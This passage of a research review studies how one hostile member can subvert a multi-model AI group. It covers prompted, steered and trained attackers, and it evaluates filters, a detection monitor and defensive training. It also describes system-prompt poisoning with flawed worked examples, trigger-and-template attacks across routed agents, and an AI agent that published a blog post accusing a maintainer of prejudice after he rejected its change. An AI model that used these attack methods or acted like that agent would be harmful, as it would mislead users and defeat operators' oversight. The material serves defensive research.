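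- The confidence filter (CP-WBFT) measures how much probability each model gave to the position it chose. An honest member sees only those at least as confident as itself, or the most confident one if nobody qualifies.
- The semantic filter (SAC) has a model rate every message and move for reliability. An honest member ignores at most one other member, and only if that member scores below it.

The table shows how often the honest members agreed.

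| Filter | No attacker | Prompted attacker | Attacker trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 32.4% | 14.0% |
| Numerical | 45.8% (not measured) | 46.9% | 23.3% |
| Confidence | 71.5% | 41.4% | 13.8% |
| Semantic | 25.1% | 29.4% | 13.7% |

The semantic filter did not improve agreement in the attacked group, which was 29.4% with the filter and 32.4% without it. Without an attacker, the filter cut agreement from 45.8% to 25.1%. The prompted attacker seems harmless under the filter, where the group agreed slightly more often with it than without it, because the filter had already lowered agreement.

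The confidence filter raised agreement under the prompted attack by 9 points, from 32.4% to 41.4%, but it raised agreement in honest groups by 25.7 points. The gap between honest and attacked groups grew from 13.4 to 30.1 points. An operator would still want the filter because it helps both kinds of group, but most of its benefit comes from better coordination rather than from stopping the attacker.

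The numerical filter probably makes agreement easier in general, but the prompted attacker still does harm. With the filter, the group agreed in 66.1% of games with the random attacker and 46.9% with the prompted one. The second rate is close to the 45.8% reported without an attacker, but that figure is copied from the undefended game, so it doesn't show that the filter removes the attack. Without an attacker, each member has only two others to read, so hiding the highest and lowest would probably leave nothing.

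A fair test needs results for honest and attacked groups, each with and without the defence. Comparing the two attacked groups shows whether the defence helps under attack, while the two honest groups show how much it worsens or improves results without an attacker.

### Finding the attacker in a debate

Ju and colleagues also used a monitor in their debates to try to identify the attacker. The monitor is Qwen3.5-9B, which also runs the honest members. It receives the finished three-round transcript without the correct answer, then labels one of the four members as the attacker or all of them as honest.

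Against the two prompted attackers that choose the best of several messages, the monitor correctly named the attacker in 27.1% of debates for one and 30.0% for the other. When there was no attacker, it accused someone in 20.5% of debates. If it spread those false accusations evenly, it would name any given member about 5% of the time. The monitor therefore detects some sign of these attackers, but it misses them in at least 70% of debates.

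Its accusations would be unreliable in practice. Suppose one debate in ten has a prompted attacker. The monitor would correctly name it in 0.1 × 0.271 = 2.7% of all debates and accuse an honest member in at least 0.9 × 0.205 = 18.5%. At most

2.7/(2.7 + 18.5) = 13%

of its accusations would be right.

Trained attackers were not consistently easier or harder to find than prompted ones. The monitor identified Han and colleagues' persuader in 59.6% of debates and Bozdag and colleagues' in 58.7%, but the group-trained attacker in only 13.0%. A monitor that finds prompted attackers may do better or much worse against a trained one.

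### Training the honest members

A defender can also make the honest members harder to persuade. Ju and colleagues ran their trained attacker against the honest members and sampled several replies from the members' model to each attacked conversation. They labelled a reply consistent if it matched the answer that member had given in the debate without an attacker, and swayed otherwise. They then trained the model to prefer consistent replies.

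Before the defensive training, the group-trained attacker lowered accuracy from 68.9% to 25.4%. After it, the honest members scored 71.3% with no attack and 68.8% under that attack. They also scored 68.1%, up from 42.8%, against the persuader by Bozdag and colleagues, which the defensive training had not included. Ju and colleagues did not test the defence on a prompted attacker or retrain either attacker against the new members.

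The training rewards a model for keeping its answer, whether or not the answer is right, so it could make the model more likely to reject valid corrections from models that aren't attacking. The higher accuracy without an attack suggests this did little harm here.

The filters were weaker in debate. For multiple-choice questions, the numerical filter hides the dissenting answer with the least support, which can also hide a correct answer that only one member gives. Under the group-trained attack, accuracy was 46.1% with this filter, 36.8% with the semantic filter and 32.3% with the confidence filter. Without an attack, no filter lowered accuracy by more than about a point. There is no result for a prompted attacker here either.

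### Prompts as the standard test attacker

The table shows which kinds of malicious member researchers used to test each defence.

| Defence | Prompted | Steered | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor and police | Yes | No | No |
| SentinelNet | Yes | No | No |
| STAR | Yes | No | No |
| Outside judge or reward model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Three filters, consensus game | Yes | No | Yes |
| Three filters, debate | No | No | Yes |
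| Training the honest members | No | No | Yes |

The consensus game was the only setting where the same defences were tested against both prompted and trained attackers, and the results did not carry over. The confidence filter raised agreement by 9 points under the prompted attack but left it unchanged under the trained one. A researcher who tested only the prompted attack would have overestimated the filter's protection against the stronger, trained attacker.

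Some defences work only if the attack is a prompt. The doctor, for example, rewrites hostile instructions, so it would not repair a fine-tuned member's altered weights.

Prompted attackers are still useful for testing defences, because they are easy to build and a defence that fails against a simple prompt has a clear weakness. Passing the test is weaker evidence, particularly when the prompt is as mild as the one Yang and colleagues used, because the defence may still fail against a better prompt or a member trained to attack.

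## What each route costs, and what deployed systems show

A hostile prompt takes little effort to write, but it works only if the attacker can get it into a member's instructions. The total effort therefore depends on what the attacker already controls. Someone who runs the member can use any route, but breaking in may take an outsider more effort than everything else. The table compares the routes, using budgets from the experiments and some estimates.

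| Route | What the attacker must control | Material | Work before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | One member's instructions | About 200 words | Writing and trial runs |
| Steering | The member's activations while it runs | Contrasting prompts and test questions | Averaging about 200 answers |
| Supervised fine-tuning | The member's weights | 964 to 7,500 bad answers | Up to about two hours on one processor |
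| Reinforcement learning | The member's weights | 5,700 questions and a reward model | Writing and scoring new answers throughout training |
| Persuader trained for a group | The member's weights, and records of the group | 11,528 logged and 2,882 live debates | Training several models |

Steering with the persona-vector recipe requires 200 answers (20 questions × 5 prompt pairs × 2 prompts per pair), plus trial runs to find a layer and a strength that work.

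### What an API allows

Many customers can reach a model only through an API, an interface that takes and returns text. They can usually write the system prompt, but they cannot steer the model because they have no access to its activations. They can fine-tune it only if the provider sells that service, and the provider can then inspect the training examples. They can still use best-of-N selection, because it needs only text.

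These limits apply to the model the attacker wants to turn hostile, not to its targets. Ju and colleagues trained their own 4-billion-parameter attacker without access to the honest members' weights. A group that accepts outside members can therefore face a trained attacker even if all its honest members are accessible only through APIs.

Their attacker knew the honest members' system prompts, which a real attacker might not. In the consensus game, the researchers also trained an imitation model that had to infer each member's personality from its behaviour. It predicted a member's first move correctly 29% of the time, compared with 59% for a model that knew the personalities. From the fourth round on, the two models were nearly equal, at 71% and 72%. Records of past games can replace much of the missing information, although this test measured only prediction.

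### Training budgets

Supervised fine-tuning required little new data in the experiment by Yang and colleagues. Their five training sets contained 7,500 mathematics problems, 6,000 pieces of insecure code, 5,000 knowledge questions, 1,818 instructions and 964 programming tasks. The three largest sets came from earlier papers, so the team needed only 2,782 new bad answers for the other two, which GPT-4o wrote. They used the insecure code to train the member for the safety tests.

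They also trained small adapters instead of the whole model. To change a d × d weight matrix, an adapter learns a d × r matrix and an r × d matrix and adds their product to the original. This requires learning 2dr numbers instead of d². With r = 16, the value they used, and d = 4,000, that is 128,000 numbers instead of 16 million, or 0.8% as many.

A rough estimate puts the computing within reach of a hobbyist. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. If the 7,500 examples average 500 tokens each, the five passes that the researchers made cover 18.75 million tokens. For a model with 7 billion weights, the total is

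6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (18.75 × 10⁶) ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁷ operations

An A100, the type of processor they used, could do this in under two hours at 40% of its top speed. Anyone who already controls a member's weights can easily afford that.

Reinforcement learning removes the need to collect wrong answers but takes more compute. Yang and colleagues used 5,700 questions and a published 8-billion-parameter reward model, which scored the answers the member model generated during training.

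Training a model to persuade a group takes more data and skill. Ju and colleagues trained a model to imitate the honest members on 11,528 logged debates, then ran 6,400 simulated debates for reinforcement learning and 2,882 live ones for the last stage. They also had to design the reward to penalise invalid, overlong and unnatural messages. Bozdag and colleagues' earlier persuader needed about 52,000 live episodes, though these were smaller than the debates, with one listener instead of three.

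The researchers say that about 3,000 logged debates would have been enough. An imitation model trained on that many predicted the members' next answers correctly 82.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for the full version. When it chose the attacker's messages, honest accuracy was only 0.3 points higher than with the full version. However, the researchers trained the attacker with the full version and used the model trained on fewer debates only for that final choice. The attack they measured used 14,410 real debates (11,528 + 2,882).

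Some of the logged debates also included a prompted attacker. Someone who only had records of honest debates would lack those examples and might have to run a prompted attack first to collect them.

### The running cost of a prompt

A prompt needs no training, but the model has to process it with every query. The prompt by Yang and colleagues is roughly 270 tokens long. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, it would add $0.00027 to the cost of a query, or $27 per 100,000 queries. In a three-round debate, the prompted model processes it three times, which raises the total to $81.

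Fine-tuning costs more at the start and adds almost nothing to each query. Training on a token takes about three times as much computing as reading one, so the training run estimated above equals 3 × 18.75 million ≈ 56 million tokens of reading. The prompt would use that much after

56.25 million/270 ≈ 208,000 queries

Fine-tuning could therefore take less computation in the long run for a busy system. It would take longer to break even on a server that reuses its computation for a repeated prompt. An attacker who alters the prompt in someone else's system may not care about the difference, because the victim pays for the extra tokens.

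A trained attacker can still need extra computation each time it runs. In every round, the attacker built by Ju and colleagues chooses among eight messages. To do so, it has to predict the three honest members' current replies and make 24 estimates of their reactions, one for each message and member. It also still has to process its hostile prompt.

A prompt is also the easiest attack to undo, because the operator only has to replace the text. Undoing fine-tuning requires restoring the member's earlier weights or retraining it. But if an operator upgrades a member to a new model and keeps its instructions, the hostile prompt may still work, whereas a steering vector or adapter would normally have to be rebuilt.

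### Who can change a member's instructions

A system's operator usually writes the instructions for its models, so a dishonest operator or employee can change them without breaking into anything. A supplier has the same power over an agent it rents out. An intruder has to gain access to instructions that someone else stored.

*System Prompt Poisoning* (Guo and Cai, 2025) lists several ways to plant a hostile system prompt. An attacker could exploit a flaw in the application or in a software library it depends on, or intercept the traffic between the application and the model. The attacker could also publish an application or library that already contains the prompt and wait for people to install it. Guo and Cai assume that one of these methods has worked, and test what the attacker can then do with the prompt.

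They define poisoning formally. Let f(s, x) be the model's response to a user's message x under the system prompt s. A poisoned prompt sₚ differs from the original sₜ in that, for some non-empty set of messages X,

f(sₚ, x) ≠ f(sₜ, x) for every x in X

This definition is so broad that it covers a single changed answer or a developer's harmless request for shorter replies. A change is an attack because of its aim, which Guo and Cai describe separately as making answers worse or inserting harmful content.

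The crudest method they test is a direct order, such as telling the model to lower every score in a task that rates the mood of sentences. A subtler method plants worked examples that reach correct conclusions through bad reasoning. For instance, an example may correctly conclude that 9.8 is greater than 9.7, but do so by treating the digits after the point as whole numbers and comparing 8 with 7. A model that copies this method will decide that 7.18 is greater than 7.8, because 18 is greater than 8. A reviewer who checked only the conclusions of the planted examples would find nothing wrong.

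Guo and Cai report that adversarial system prompts worked in mathematics, coding, logic and language tasks without a jailbreak, and that asking the model to reason step by step did not prevent the damage. They tested one model at a time. In a group, the other models might catch the error or adopt it.

*Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) studies an attacker whose position is closer to the supplier's. In the paper's simulation, a client agent splits a request into parts and sends each part to a remote agent whose instructions the client cannot see. The attacker hides a template in one remote agent and puts a trigger phrase in the user's request. The template and the trigger are each meant to look harmless alone, and the attack starts only when the part with the trigger reaches the altered agent.

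The chance of that happening depends on the router. For a part of the request that concerns a user's account, Arif and colleagues set it at

P(altered agent) = α without the trigger, and α + ρ with it

up to a maximum of 1. Here α is the router's normal tendency to send account requests to that agent, and ρ is the extra pull of the trigger. With α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, the trigger raises the chance from 30% to 80%. If the template then works 90% of the time, the attack succeeds in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of attempts.

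Arif and colleagues used an optimiser to choose the positions of the trigger and template and the value of ρ, and report that this made the attack much more successful. But they also say the attacker cannot modify the router. In a real system, the attacker would have to find a phrase that attracts the router, and its pull might be much weaker than the ρ the optimiser chose. The attacker also has to control both the user's request and the remote agent's template, which is more access than an ordinary hostile prompt requires.

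An attack counted as successful when the altered agent's output contained a reserved marker, so the success rate measures how often the hidden instructions took effect, not how much harm followed. Filters that inspect one message at a time did not reliably stop the attack. Testing the altered agent alone on ordinary questions would probably miss it too, because the template is designed to do nothing without the trigger.

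### Changed instructions in deployed systems

Several public incidents show what a changed prompt or persona file can do to a deployed bot. Each incident involved a single bot, so none shows someone turning one member of a multi-model system against the rest. The group results in the earlier sections all come from experiments.

In February 2026, an AI agent on GitHub proposed a small change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, rejected it. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026). The agent's anonymous operator later called the project a social experiment and said he had neither ordered the post nor read it before it appeared, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

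The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that keeps an agent's personality in a text file. Jonas, a blogger, writes that the operator gave the agent aggressive, high-status traits in this file but no order to do harm. This description is second-hand, but if it is accurate, the file resembled a persona prompt.

The Decoder reports that the operator also switched between models from different companies, so the file is a plausible but unproven cause of the attack on Shambaugh.

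The evidence is better for Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. In February 2025, Grok briefly censored sources that said Elon Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

On 14 May 2025 someone changed the prompt again, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide". VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes xAI as saying that the unauthorised change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which is close to an assigned-answer prompt. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* reports that the change bypassed the company's review process and that xAI did not say who made it. xAI then began publishing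 Grok's prompts.

Publication did not prevent the next incident, in July 2025, when Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. xAI blamed a code update on 7 July that had brought back old instructions for 16 hours, as quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. One of them described Grok as unafraid to offend politically correct people, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points instead to xAI's edit of the public prompt over the preceding holiday weekend, which told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Both changes came before the posts, so their timing doesn't show which one mattered more.

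xAI has also used prompt changes as a repair. When Grok 4 began searching for Musk's views before giving its own opinion, the company edited the prompt to call for independent analysis, as Willison reports.

The *New York Times* came closest to a controlled test. Its reporters used the API to ask Grok 41 political questions under system prompts that xAI had used at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. When asked whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer under the May prompt but took a position under the July one. The test is stronger evidence of a prompt's effect than the timing of the incidents on X, because the reporters supplied the old prompts themselves.
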